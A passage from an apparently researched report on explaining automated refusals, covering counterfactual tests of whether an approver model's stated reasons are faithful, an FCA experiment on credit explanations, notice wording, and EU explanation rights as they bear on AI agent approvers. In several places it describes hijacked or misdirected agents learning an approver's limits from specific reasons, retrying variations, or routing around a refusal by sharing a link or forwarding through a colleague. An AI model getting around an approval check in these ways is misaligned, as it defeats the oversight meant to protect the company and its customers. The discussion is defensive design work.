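2. Rerun the decision with the cited factor removed.
3. Rerun it with nothing changed, to see how often the answer changes by chance.
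4. Rerun it without a factor that the rationale did not cite, as a control.

For the accountant's email, the operator would remove the column of bank details. For the control, the operator would instead remove a column of similar size, such as order dates, because any deletion shortens the file and a reviewer might be more lenient with short files.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment of this type, run at the bank BNY. Eight models or model settings rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5 and named the three factors that had most influenced each rating. The researchers then removed one factor at a time and ran each altered prompt three times. In 25.8% of the responses, the model had left out a factor that affected the rating more than at least one of the three it had named. That is a high figure because each prompt contained only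 three or four risks, so there were few to leave out. The figure was 57.6% when the same models matched clients with financial advisers using profiles of 18 facts.

Some factors also appeared in the models' explanations because they were prominent. Attempts to bypass a model's safety rules were the most frequently cited risk, but requests for harmful or illegal help affected the ratings more. An operator who counted cited reasons would misjudge which factors affect its reviewer's ratings.

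More reasoning reduced one type of omission. Pawar and colleagues also ran a sufficiency test, which keeps one factor and removes the others to see whether the answer stays the same. By this measure, GPT-5.4 left out a stronger factor in 25% of its risk ratings with reasoning switched off and in 3% at the highest setting. For the choice of adviser, the rate fell from 76% but was still 40% at the highest setting.

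The result depends on how the operator removes a factor. A blank field can itself look suspicious, so Pawar and colleagues replaced facts in the client profiles with very different ones. When they instead replaced a risky passage in a prompt with another of the same kind, about 31% of the ratings for the top-ranked factor still changed by at least one point. Without such comparisons, an operator could mistake a reviewer's sensitivity to wording for evidence that its stated reason was right.

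### An invented result

Suppose an operator tests 200 refusals from the past week, each with one cited factor, and gets the following results.

| Rerun | Refusals that became approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited factor removed | 150 | 75% |
| Nothing changed | 12 | 6% |
| Uncited factor removed | 18 | 9% |

Guan and colleagues measure the effect of a change by subtracting the rate without it from the rate with it:

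$$\text{effect} = \frac{150}{200} - \frac{12}{200} = 0.75 - 0.06 = 0.69.$$

With 200 refusals, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The cited factors therefore had a real effect, much larger than the three-point effect of the uncited factors, which could be chance. If removing uncited factors had reversed 140 refusals, the operator would have learned that the reviewer reverses most refusals after almost any edit, and the 150 reversals from removing cited factors would be weak evidence about its reasons.

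The result describes the reviewer's reasons as a group. It doesn't establish that the reason for any particular refusal was right, because chance reversals may be concentrated in a few borderline cases. The 12 chance reversals could come from 24 refusals that the reviewer would reverse half the time, while the other 176 never change. For one of those 24, a single approval after the cited factor is removed is no evidence that the factor caused the refusal. If someone disputes a refusal, the operator should rerun the case several times with the factor and several times without it. A case that the reviewer would approve half the time would produce five approvals in a row only about 3% of the time.

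Picking out the successes afterwards also exaggerates the effect. If removing a factor has no effect on any refusal, about half of the measured effects will still be above zero by chance, and an average over those alone would look like a real effect. Guan and colleagues avoid this by using 60% of their runs to decide which cases show an effect and the other 40% to measure its size.

If removing a factor reliably reverses the reviewer's decision, that shows only that the decision depended on the factor, but not why. The reviewer may have refused an email containing bank details because they are sensitive, or because they matched an example in its instructions. The refusal may also have depended on other factors. If the reviewer objects to bank details only when the recipient is outside the company, then either removing the details or switching to an internal recipient would reverse the refusal,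 and a rationale that cites only one of these factors is correct but incomplete.

The same procedure works for approvals, where mistakes can do more harm. If a rationale cites a sentence in the user's message as permission, the operator can delete the sentence and rerun the decision. If the reviewer still approves, the approval did not depend on that permission.

### True reasons that fail the test

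In the example, the reviewer still refused in 50 cases after the cited factor was removed. Some of the reasons may have been false. In other cases the removal may have been incomplete, for instance if the bank details were deleted but the file was still named "customer_bank_details". A second reason may also have been enough for a refusal, as in the earlier example of a file with both bank details and passport numbers. "Bank details" would then be a true reason, even though removing them alone would not change the decision.

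Arunkumar gives an example from the federal public housing rules, which bar a family that has net assets above $100,000 or owns a suitable home. A language model explained one refusal by the assets alone. The explanation was correct, but a family that brought its assets under the limit would still have been refused because of the home.

Such overlaps are common in rules that list several independent grounds for refusal. In Arunkumar's version of the rules for food assistance, 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of facts that led to a refusal had at least two reasons. These are counts of possible cases, so the share among real applicants may differ. In six of the seven rule systems he studied, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons could not have been reversed by any single correction. Policies for agents are often similar lists, so an operator shouldn't treat the 25% of refusals that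 stood as the rate of false reasons.

The sufficiency test can separate some of these cases. If the reviewer still refuses a file that contains bank details but no other cause for concern, the bank details were enough. The operator can also remove factors in pairs. Ten factors make 45 pairs, far fewer than the combinations that Shapley methods have to run for scoring models. Asking the reviewer for every ground at the start also helps. In Arunkumar's tests, asking for every rule that caused the refusal improved all 14 open models that had much room to improve. The operator can then remove all the cited grounds together. If the refusal still stands, the list is incomplete or wrong.

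### Storage and retired models

The rerun test needs the same model as well as the same input. A company can keep a copy of a scoring model or of a language model with public weights, but it uses most commercial models through a supplier, which may update or withdraw them. Running the old input on a new model cannot show why the old one refused the accountant's email last spring.

An operator should therefore run the test regularly on a sample of recent decisions and keep the results. In the earlier example of 100,000 reviewed actions, one rerun of each type for all 483 refusals would add only 1,449 runs, or about 1.4%. Privacy is a bigger problem than the extra runs, since the exact input may contain bank details that an operator would otherwise leave out of its log. If the operator runs the test while full records still exist, it can delete the sensitive input afterwards and still have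 the results.

Even then, the result applies only to the model version and instructions that were tested. If either changes, the operator has to test again before relying on the earlier figure.

### A written rationale or a code from a list

An approver can give its reason in free text or as a code from a fixed list, such as "bank details" or "unknown recipient". Codes are easier to test. Pawar and colleagues compared 13 ways of asking for reasons and found that using fixed names for factors made the answers much more stable when they repeated the same query. Instability fell from 0.858 to 0.240 for the risk ratings and from 0.929 to 0.235 for the choice of adviser. Part of the difference comes from wording, since free text can describe one factor in many ways. Stable reasons can still be inaccurate, and the omissions and misplaced emphasis in their main experiment all occurred with fixed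 names.

Reason codes have to be specific enough for an operator to remove what they refer to and rerun the review. "Data exfiltration" describes the whole act, so an operator can't delete it from the email. If the code is "bank details" and points to the column, the operator can delete that column and check whether the reviewer's decision changes.

A written rationale can include reasons that are not on the list. It may show, for example, that the reviewer mistook the accountant for a competitor with a similar name. A reviewer that can only choose a code would have to pick the nearest one, which the comments on Regulation B forbid lenders to do with their checklists. It is better to record a code, a pointer to the part of the input it refers to, and the free text, and to let the reviewer choose "other" when no code fits. The operator can then test the coded reasons in bulk and read the free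 text under "other" for reasons to add to the list.

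## Wording reasons so that they inform and do not mislead

A stated reason can be faithful and still leave its reader unable to tell whether the decision was right. "Bank details" may be the true reason a reviewer refused the accountant's email, but the office manager may also need to know which column the reviewer meant and what else it had seen. However, in the largest experiment described here, fuller explanations of credit decisions made people worse at spotting two of three kinds of wrong refusal, and more confident that they could challenge one.

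### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

The United Kingdom has no specific rule that lenders must explain an algorithm's part in a credit decision. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, in which 8,860 UK adults recruited online each judged five credit card applications. Participants imagined being the applicant and read a profile they were to treat as true. They then read the lender's decision and an explanation of it, and chose to accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know". The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for correct answers.

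To create the cases, the researchers used real credit files to build a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a short series of yes-or-no questions. It predicted whether an applicant would miss a payment in the next 12 months. One of the five decisions was a correct acceptance and one a correct refusal. The other three were wrong refusals:

- Wrong input: the lender's data included a debt collection account that was not in the applicant's profile.
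- Overreliance on one factor: the algorithm turned down someone with an income of £180,000 because of a single debt collection account.
- Ignored factor: the algorithm turned down someone with an income of £280,000 because of a late payment and heavy borrowing, and never considered the income.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, assigned at random:

- The data list gave all six facts available to the algorithm, with the applicant's figure, the average for past applicants and the source of each. It warned that the algorithm did not always consider every fact.
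- The factor list gave only the facts that the algorithm had used for this applicant, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt.
- The combined explanation gave the same facts as the factor list and added the averages and sources.
- The last kind was the combined explanation plus the decision rule, for instance that the lender rejects anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts.

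The table gives the results for the data list as percentages, and for the other explanations as differences from it in percentage points.

| | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong input | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
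| Overreliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Thought the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how people judged the two correct decisions. The factor list and the combined explanation helped people slightly in judging the refusal based on a wrong input, the only error they could confirm by comparing the explanation with the profile. All three fuller explanations made people more likely to accept the other two wrong refusals. A lender that chose its wording by asking customers whether they had enough information would have picked the combined explanation plus rule, which produced the most mistakes.

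The overall score is a poor guide because three of the four refusals were wrong. Someone who challenged every refusal and accepted the one approval without reading any explanation would have scored 80%, higher than the average in any of the three groups with fuller explanations. The separate results for each kind of error are more informative.

### Whether readers found the right fault

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports the reasons participants chose from a list when they challenged a decision. When the decision used a wrong input, 69% of challengers in the data list group identified the fault correctly, compared with 78% to 80% in the other groups. When the decision ignored a factor, the data list group did better, with 61% of challengers correct compared with 41% to 45% in the other groups.

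Multiplying these figures by the share who challenged each decision gives the share of all participants who both objected and knew why. For the wrong input, that share was about 64% with the data list and 73% to 76% with the fuller explanations. For the ignored factor, it was 31% with the data list and 14% to 17% with the fuller explanations. The fuller explanations therefore helped with wrong inputs more than the two-point gain suggests, but they about halved the share who could say that the algorithm had ignored something.

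This matters for agents because a reviewer who objects for the wrong reason may fix the wrong thing. If the approver refused the accountant's email without considering the company contract that lets the accountant receive bank details, correcting the contact list won't prevent the same refusal next quarter.

### Why more explanation might hurt

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that a simple error is easier to see when there is less to read. The data list had six rows, while the factor list sometimes had only one, so a false debt collection account stood out more there. They point out that this advantage could reverse for an algorithm that uses many factors.

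The second hypothesis is that people who are told the algorithm's logic check whether the algorithm followed it, when they should ask whether the logic makes sense. Someone who reads that the lender rejects applicants with a debt collection account, and sees that this applicant has one, may not go on to question the rule. Working out that the decision follows from the rule could also explain the extra confidence.

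Part of the result has a simpler explanation. In the ignored-factor case, the data list showed the applicant's income of £280,000 beside an average of £43,166. The three fuller explanations left income out because the algorithm hadn't used it, so participants had to remember it from the profile or look back. They may have missed the error because these explanations omitted income, whatever else they contained.

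The effect of the decision rule is easier to interpret, because the two combined explanations were otherwise identical. Adding the rule lowered detection of overreliance from 71% to 59%, of the ignored factor from 36% to 31%, and of the wrong input from 95% to 93%. This supports the second hypothesis, although the rule's wording may have contributed. "Greater than 0.5" is an odd way to say "one or more". The rule also ended with an instruction to reject the application, while participants read in the same message that the tool only helped staff find risky cases and never rejected anyone on its own. Only about a third of the participants who saw the rule correctly described the algorithm's role, compared with 45% of those who saw the same explanation without it.

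A United States adverse action notice is most like the factor list, but it usually omits each factor's importance and direction. Ruth Alvarez's letter from Lakeside named the three factors that led to her loan being denied. If Lakeside's scoring system had left out something in her favour, such as large savings, the letter would not have helped her notice.

### What the experiment leaves open

The participants judged imaginary applications, with only a small payment at stake. In the overreliance and ignored-factor cases, "wrong" meant that the refusal conflicted with the researchers' own prediction, which nobody in the experiment could check. The applicant with the £280,000 income had a recent late payment and was using 80% of the available credit, so accepting that refusal was not unreasonable. Each error also appeared in only one case, so some of the differences may be peculiar to those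 cases.

No group went without an explanation. The experiment therefore can't show that any of the four was better than none.

The experiment's most important gap for agents is that none of its five cases was a wrong approval. An explanation that reassures people about a refusal might also reassure them about an approval, which would be more dangerous. Reviewers of agents may also perform differently from the public because they know the business and can often open the file in question, but they may read hundreds of refusals, while the participants judged five applications.

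### Reasons assume that one thing can change at a time

The experiment tested whether readers can tell that a decision is wrong. Readers also use reasons to decide what to do next, and Barocas and colleagues argue that lists of factors can mislead them about this. A list treats each factor as something a person can change while everything else stays the same.

In their main example, a lender considers only income and length of employment. Suppose an applicant could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying six more months in the same job. If the applicant moves to a job that pays $5,000 more, length of employment drops to zero and the lender may refuse again. If the applicant waits for a raise, length of employment grows at the same time, so a raise of less than $5,000 may be enough. A notice that mentions only income would mislead the applicant in both cases.

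The applicant may not know that length of employment counts. Someone advised to earn more and reduce debt could reasonably change jobs to do so, because the advice leaves out what has to stay the same. A model could also give higher scores to people with two to four years in a job than to those with five or more, so a stated reason of "length of employment" might mean too short or too long.

To advise an applicant on the easiest change, a lender also has to know how hard each change would be for that applicant. To compare factors measured in dollars with factors measured in years, lenders typically scale them by how much they vary in the lender's data. A year of employment might then count as much as $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at another. Neither figure reflects whether a particular applicant already has a better job offer or needs the current job's health insurance. A lender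 could find out by collecting more personal information, but that would intrude further into the applicant's life.

Barocas and colleagues observe that choosing which factors to mention gives the lender power over the applicant. A lender could, for example, recommend the changes that lead to the loan with the most profitable interest rate. Showing applicants many possible changes would limit this power, but would eventually reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

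An agent's changes have side effects too. If an agent learns only that the attachment contains bank details, it might put the full spreadsheet in a shared folder and email the accountant a link. The email would no longer have an attachment, but the bank details would still leave the company. The approver therefore has to judge the new action as a whole, not just check that the agent has dealt with the stated reason.

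Acting on advice is less of a problem for an agent than for a loan applicant, since an agent can make most changes in seconds. Advice to an agent is also easier to keep valid. Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant who spends a year following a notice may face different criteria, and some scholars want lenders to honour the earlier advice. An approver could promise to honour its advice for a few minutes. But it should promise this only for an exact file that it has already checked, since a hijacked agent could exploit a broader promise.

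### How often the listed factors could change the outcome

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* measures how often a list of reasons contains anything that would help the applicant. For each factor, the researchers work out which other values the applicant could reach, and count how many would lead to approval:

$$\text{responsiveness} = \frac{\text{reachable values that lead to approval}}{\text{all reachable values}}$$

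In one of the paper's examples, the applicant is 24 years old and has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so having a guarantor scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

The researchers trained models on three public credit datasets and used SHAP and LIME, the tools compared in FinRegLab's test, to pick up to four reasons for each refusal. The table shows how many refused applicants could have been approved by changing one factor, and how many got a list of reasons that included at least one such factor.

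| Data and model | Could win approval with one change | SHAP list included such a factor | LIME list included such a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit, logistic regression | 41% | 23% | 7% |
| Home equity credit, gradient-boosted | 25% | 18% | 7% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 74% | 0% | 8% |
| German Credit, gradient-boosted | 68% | 1% | 0% |
| GiveMeCredit, logistic regression | 72% | 53% | 35% |
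| GiveMeCredit, gradient-boosted | 76% | 57% | 58% |

Depending on the data, model and tool, between 42% and 100% of the lists contained no factor that could have reversed the refusal on its own. Some of these failures were unavoidable, because 59% of applicants refused by the logistic regression on home equity credit either needed to change several factors together or could not get approval at all. SHAP listed a useful factor for slightly over half of the rest. On the German data, about three-quarters of refused applicants could have been approved by changing one factor, but SHAP listed such a factor for none of them. Excluding factors that nobody can change, such as age, improved the lists, but 31% to 80% still contained no useful factor.

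Even a useful factor can mislead if the notice doesn't say how far or in which direction to change it. One applicant was using 99% of the available credit, and the model would have approved this person at 66% but not at 55%. Another, who earned 4,100 a month, could have been approved only by earning at least 581 less. Barocas and colleagues doubt that a real lender would be allowed to use a model that rewarded lower earnings, and the researchers did not examine any lender's notices. The percentages are therefore evidence about the methods and don't measure how many real letters are useless.

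The study suggests giving reasons only to people who could win approval with a single change, and handling the others differently, for example by alerting a regulator when someone's refusal can't be changed. United States law doesn't permit lenders to withhold reasons on that ground. It would also be a bad rule for accountability. Barocas and colleagues note that the factors a person can't change may be the most important to disclose, since they may show that the decision was unfair. Similarly, an applicant can't undo a late payment that was recorded by mistake, but can show that the record is wrong if told about it.

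An approver can avoid this conflict by stating separately why it refused a request and whether any change would make the request acceptable. If an agent proposes to delete the company's only backup, the notice should give the reason for refusal and add that the approver will not accept any version of the request. Otherwise, the agent may keep trying variations.

### What people do with real notices

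There is little field evidence on what people do after receiving an adverse action notice. The CFPB (2012) estimated that in 2010 and 2011 about a million consumers a year obtained their credit files from the national credit bureaus after a notice of adverse action or less favourable terms. They were a small share of the up to 44 million people a year who obtained their files.

This figure doesn't show what share of recipients acted, because the CFPB did not report how many notices lenders had sent. It also doesn't show how many of the million found an error. The bureaus received about eight million disputes in 2011, but the CFPB could not connect them to the people who had seen their files, and some people dispute an item as soon as a lender mentions it. These figures also don't include people who threw the letter away, or those who read the reasons, paid off a card and applied again a year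 later.

Agent operators are better placed to collect such evidence. After a refusal, they can see whether the agent sent a corrected request, tried to get around the refusal or gave up, and whether a person asked for the decision to be changed. If they randomly varied the wording of the reasons, they could compare the results within weeks.

### Three wordings for one refusal

Suppose the company's software has refused to send the spreadsheet, and the office manager is checking whether the refusal was right. The first of the three possible notices below is vague.

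> Refused under the data protection policy.

Like "blocked by policy", this gives the office manager nothing to check.

> Refused because the recipient is outside the company.

This reason is true, since the software would have let a colleague receive the same file. It would let the office manager notice if the contact list had wrongly marked a colleague as an outsider. But the accountant does work elsewhere, so the reason doesn't help here. The office manager might conclude that the agent can never email the accountant. The agent might send the file to a colleague to forward, and the bank details would still leave the company.

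> The approver refused this action because column F of customers.xlsx ("Account no.") appears to contain 412 customers' bank account numbers, and the recipient, Ortega Accounting, is outside the company. The approver also received your request for "the quarter's figures", but not the company's contracts. You can submit a copy without column F for a new decision.

The table compares what the office manager could catch with each notice.

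| What may have gone wrong | Policy named | Recipient named | Specific facts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contact list wrongly treats the recipient as an outsider | No | Yes | Yes |
| Column F contains customer numbers, not bank accounts | No | No | Yes |
| A contract allows the accountant to receive bank details | No | No | Yes |
| The agent attached more than the office manager asked for | No | No | Yes |

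The last notice follows the FCA's data list in mentioning information beyond the stated reason. It states only that the approver "received" the request, not whether the approver used or ignored it, because only a rerun could show whether a language model had relied on the request. The notice could be more definite if the approver applied fixed rules. It can't list everything the approver did not see, so the operator would have to decide in advance which sources matter most, such as contracts and earlier permissions.

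The notice also leaves out the exact text of the rule, because showing it made errors harder to detect in the FCA's experiment. The decision record should still contain the rule for anyone who wants to check it. If someone has to judge whether the refusal was sensible, the operator could show them the request and the facts, ask for their judgement, and then show the rule. The experiment did not test this order, so the operator would need to test whether it helps.

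Plain words can still mislead. *Designing disclosures to improve consumer financial decision making* (Hogarth and Merry, 2010) describes how Federal Reserve staff tested the wording of credit card and mortgage disclosures on consumers. Some readers thought "default rate", which meant the higher interest rate after a late payment, was the normal rate, like the default setting on a computer. "Penalty APR" (annual percentage rate) worked better. Similarly, in a notice about an agent, "unauthorised recipient" might suggest that the accountant had done something wrong, when it only meant that the address was missing from a list. The longer wording "This address is not in the company's contact list" is harder to misread.

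People may also not finish reading a long notice. Several people who looked at a booklet on adjustable-rate mortgages thought the content was helpful but said they probably wouldn't read it all. A notice about an agent should therefore include only facts that its reader could recognise as wrong or act on.

### Testing the wording on readers

In the FCA's experiment, asking readers whether a notice was clear would have given the wrong answer. The Federal Reserve's interviewers set practical problems instead. For example, they asked readers whether the bank would charge a fee if they won the lottery and paid off the mortgage after a year. Hogarth and Merry report that many readers understood there was a penalty for early repayment, but some thought it would not apply if they sold the house or refinanced the loan. The Federal Reserve proposed a new form that mentions both cases.

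An operator can test notices about agents in a similar way:

1. Collect past refusals that experts agree were correct, and others that they agree were wrong.
2. Make further wrong cases by planting one fault in each, such as a mislabelled column, a missing contract or a rule that is too broad.
3. Show each reader a mixture of correct and wrong decisions, with the wording assigned at random.
4. Ask whether the decision should stand and, if not, what is wrong with it.
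5. Report the results separately for each kind of fault and for correct decisions.

Including correct decisions in the test keeps a wording from scoring well just because it makes people suspicious. In the earlier example of 100,000 reviewed actions, 400 of the 483 refusals were mistaken. Suppose all 400 resulted from an ignored fact, and a reviewer caught them at the rates in the FCA's experiment. The reviewer would catch about 204 with the data list and 124 with the combined explanation plus rule. But about 6% of the FCA's participants failed to accept the correct refusal, and if the reviewer overturned 6% of the 83 correct refusals, about five harmful actions would go ahead. If each harmful action is a hundred times as bad as a needless refusal, those five would do more damage than leaving all 400 mistakes uncorrected. A small rise in wrongly overturned refusals could therefore cancel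 out a large improvement in error detection.

The operator should test approvals in the same way, by asking readers to find harmful actions that the approver let through. Wording that works for refusals may not work for approvals.

Detecting a smaller difference between wordings takes more readers. The FCA planned for 2,215 people in each group so that it could detect a difference of five percentage points. An operator would need about 90 readers for each wording to detect a drop from 51% to 31% in the share who notice an error, if each reader judged one wrong decision and the operator accepted the usual 20% chance of missing a real difference.

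Few companies have 180 people who review agents, but a small test can still reveal a bad notice. The Federal Reserve interviewed people in rounds of seven to ten, asked them to think aloud as they read, and revised the form after each round. If all eight readers in a test fail to notice that column F contains customer numbers, the true detection rate is unlikely to be above about 31%. The operator can then rewrite the notice and test it on eight new readers.

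## Deciding who is told the reason and how it can be contested

The most specific of the three notices about the accountant's email included the column, the number of customers and the recipient. It suits the office manager, who already has the file. If the company sent it to the 412 customers, they would learn about the company's dealings with its accountant. If a hijacked agent received it, the agent would learn what the approver looks for. An operator therefore has to decide how much of the reason to give each reader, and what that reader can do if the decision was wrong.

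### Five readers of one refusal

| Reader | What the reader has to decide | What to provide | Main risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | What to try next | The fault in its own proposal, and whether any version would be acceptable | A badly directed agent learns where the limit lies |
| The user (the office manager) | Whether the refusal was right | The facts behind it, and how to contest it | The reason may reveal something the user is not entitled to know |
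| The operator's staff | Whether a rule or data source needs correcting | The rule, the source of each fact, and similar cases | The log becomes a record of employees' work |
| An affected third party (a customer) | Whether to object or take precautions | What happened to that person's own data | The notice exposes other people's data |
| An auditor | Whether the approver works as the operator believes | The full decision record, under controlled access | Copies of sensitive records spread |

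The agent is the hardest of these readers to explain a decision to, because a specific reason can help both an honest agent and a hijacked one, and the approver usually can't tell from one request which it is dealing with. The approver can reduce the risk by describing the proposal without revealing the policy. For example, "The attachment contains bank account numbers" describes a file the agent has already read, so the agent learns only that the numbers affected the decision. Stating how many account numbers the policy allows would mainly help an agent that wanted to send some.

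A limit on repeated refusals also helps, because an agent learns more with each specific reason it receives. Claude Code and Codex both stop after three refusals in a row. An operator that runs many agents on related tasks should also count their refusals together.

The user should receive the reason from the approver's software, because the agent may misstate it when passing it on. But users aren't entitled to every reason. Suppose the approver refused the email because the company was secretly investigating the accountant for fraud. The company could tell the office manager only that it has restricted mail to that address and that a named colleague can review the restriction. Because an operator could use such a vague notice to cover a bad decision, somebody other than the person who wrote it should be able to see the real reason.

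### The SCHUFA ruling

European courts have dealt with the conflict between explanation and secrecy in disputes about credit scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

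The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender had refused the loan.

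In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision by producing a score if the lender draws strongly on that score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. Otherwise, the lender would owe an explanation that only the agency could give, and the refusal might go unexplained. As Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

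The ruling doesn't cover the accountant's email, since refusing to send it has no legal or similarly significant effect on a person. But the same problem can arise when a company buys its approver from a supplier. The company has to answer the office manager's complaint, but the supplier may be the only one who knows what the approver received and why it refused, so the contract should require the supplier to provide that information. The court's focus on who actually determined the result also helps when a person signs off on a model's recommendation. If the person almost always agrees, the reason has to come from the model.

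### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the other leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

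In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled against the agency. The agency had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" in her score, which did not let her understand how it had reached the result. The decision became final, but the agency provided nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, considered the duty fulfilled. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court.

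That court found clear signs that the agency's explanation was false. The score the agency had shown CK indicated very good credit, yet the phone company had received an assessment that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert said CK needed at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had produced by the same method during the six months before and after hers.

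The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The complexity of its system does not excuse it from this duty. The CFPB took the same position on complexity in the circular it has since withdrawn.

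The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither the formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The CJEU tied this requirement to the purpose of the explanation, which is to let people express their view and contest the decision. Few people could use a scoring formula for that, and participants in the FCA's experiment were worse at finding errors when they saw the decision rule. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in the data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might say that CK would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

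This goes further than United States law, under which a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how it counted. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the duty as showing which data the company used and how it used them. Ruth Alvarez's letter from Lakeside would probably fall short in Austria because it shows only which data the lender used. But a statement of what changes would have altered the result can still omit a great deal. CK might learn that three years at one address would have been enough, but not that her age or sex had also lowered the score.

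The ruling also means that if the agency really had assessed CK as a bad risk while showing her a good score, it had to explain the difference to her. A similar discrepancy would arise with an agent if the notice gave one reason and the decision record gave another. Only someone who can see both would spot the mismatch, so the operator should compare them regularly, without waiting for a complaint.

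### Who weighs a claim of secrecy

The CJEU accepted that trade secrets and other people's data can justify withholding some of the information covered by the GDPR's right of access. A company that wants to withhold information must give what it claims is protected to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person may see all, part or none of it. Even if the person may see none of the protected material, the company can't use secrecy as a reason to tell them nothing at all.

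Austrian law generally denied access when disclosure would endanger a business or trade secret. The court held that the GDPR rules out this provision because an authority or court has to weigh each case individually. The same procedure applies to the list of other people's scores, which the authority or court could examine without giving it to CK.

This arrangement resembles the split between a reason notice and a decision record. CK gets an explanation short enough to act on, while the authority or court gets enough detail to check whether that explanation is true.

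Secrecy has a better justification in agent approvals than it had in CK's case. The agency wanted to protect the commercial value of its method, whereas an operator that withholds a detection rule may be protecting its customers. But an operator could defend almost any vague notice on security grounds, so the team that wrote the policy shouldn't have the last word on whether it must stay secret. An internal auditor could decide in a large company, but a small one may have to pay someone from outside, just as the Vienna court needed an expert. Paying for an outside review is reasonable when a refusal matters, but not for every blocked email.

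The main weakness of the European procedure is that it is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling. The case then had to return to the court in Vienna, because the CJEU interprets the law but does not decide the dispute.

### Newer European rights and when they apply

Two newer laws add rights to explanation. *The Right to Explanation of a Credit Score* examines how they overlap with the GDPR.

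| Law | When the right arises | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | An explanation and, in most cases, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | A consumer credit assessment that involves automated processing | An explanation, a chance to give a view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision |
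| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on certain high-risk AI systems that has significant effects | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 18* (2023), a consumer can ask for a review even if a loan officer took part in the decision, because the assessment only has to "involve" automated processing. A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also state in the rejection that it did so, that the applicant has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

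The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48* (2023) required member states to pass the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. On 1 October 2026 the European Commission gave 16 late states two more months to act, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). Spain had still not adopted its law when the November date passed, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). Until national law puts a directive into effect, a consumer generally can't enforce it against a private lender, but applicants in those countries still have their rights under the GDPR.

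Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives a right to an explanation to people who believe that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

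The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. EU lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, but they postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring and similar systems as high-risk. Article 86 is therefore in force but probably has little practical effect before then. Even after that date, it may not cover many older systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly, with separate rules for public authorities.

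These laws could apply when a refused action would have benefited a particular person, although none of them was written for an agent's failed attempt to send an email. For example, if an approver automatically stopped an agent from paying someone's insurance claim, that person might be entitled to an explanation, even though the approver gave its immediate answer to the agent.

### Correcting a credit file in the United States

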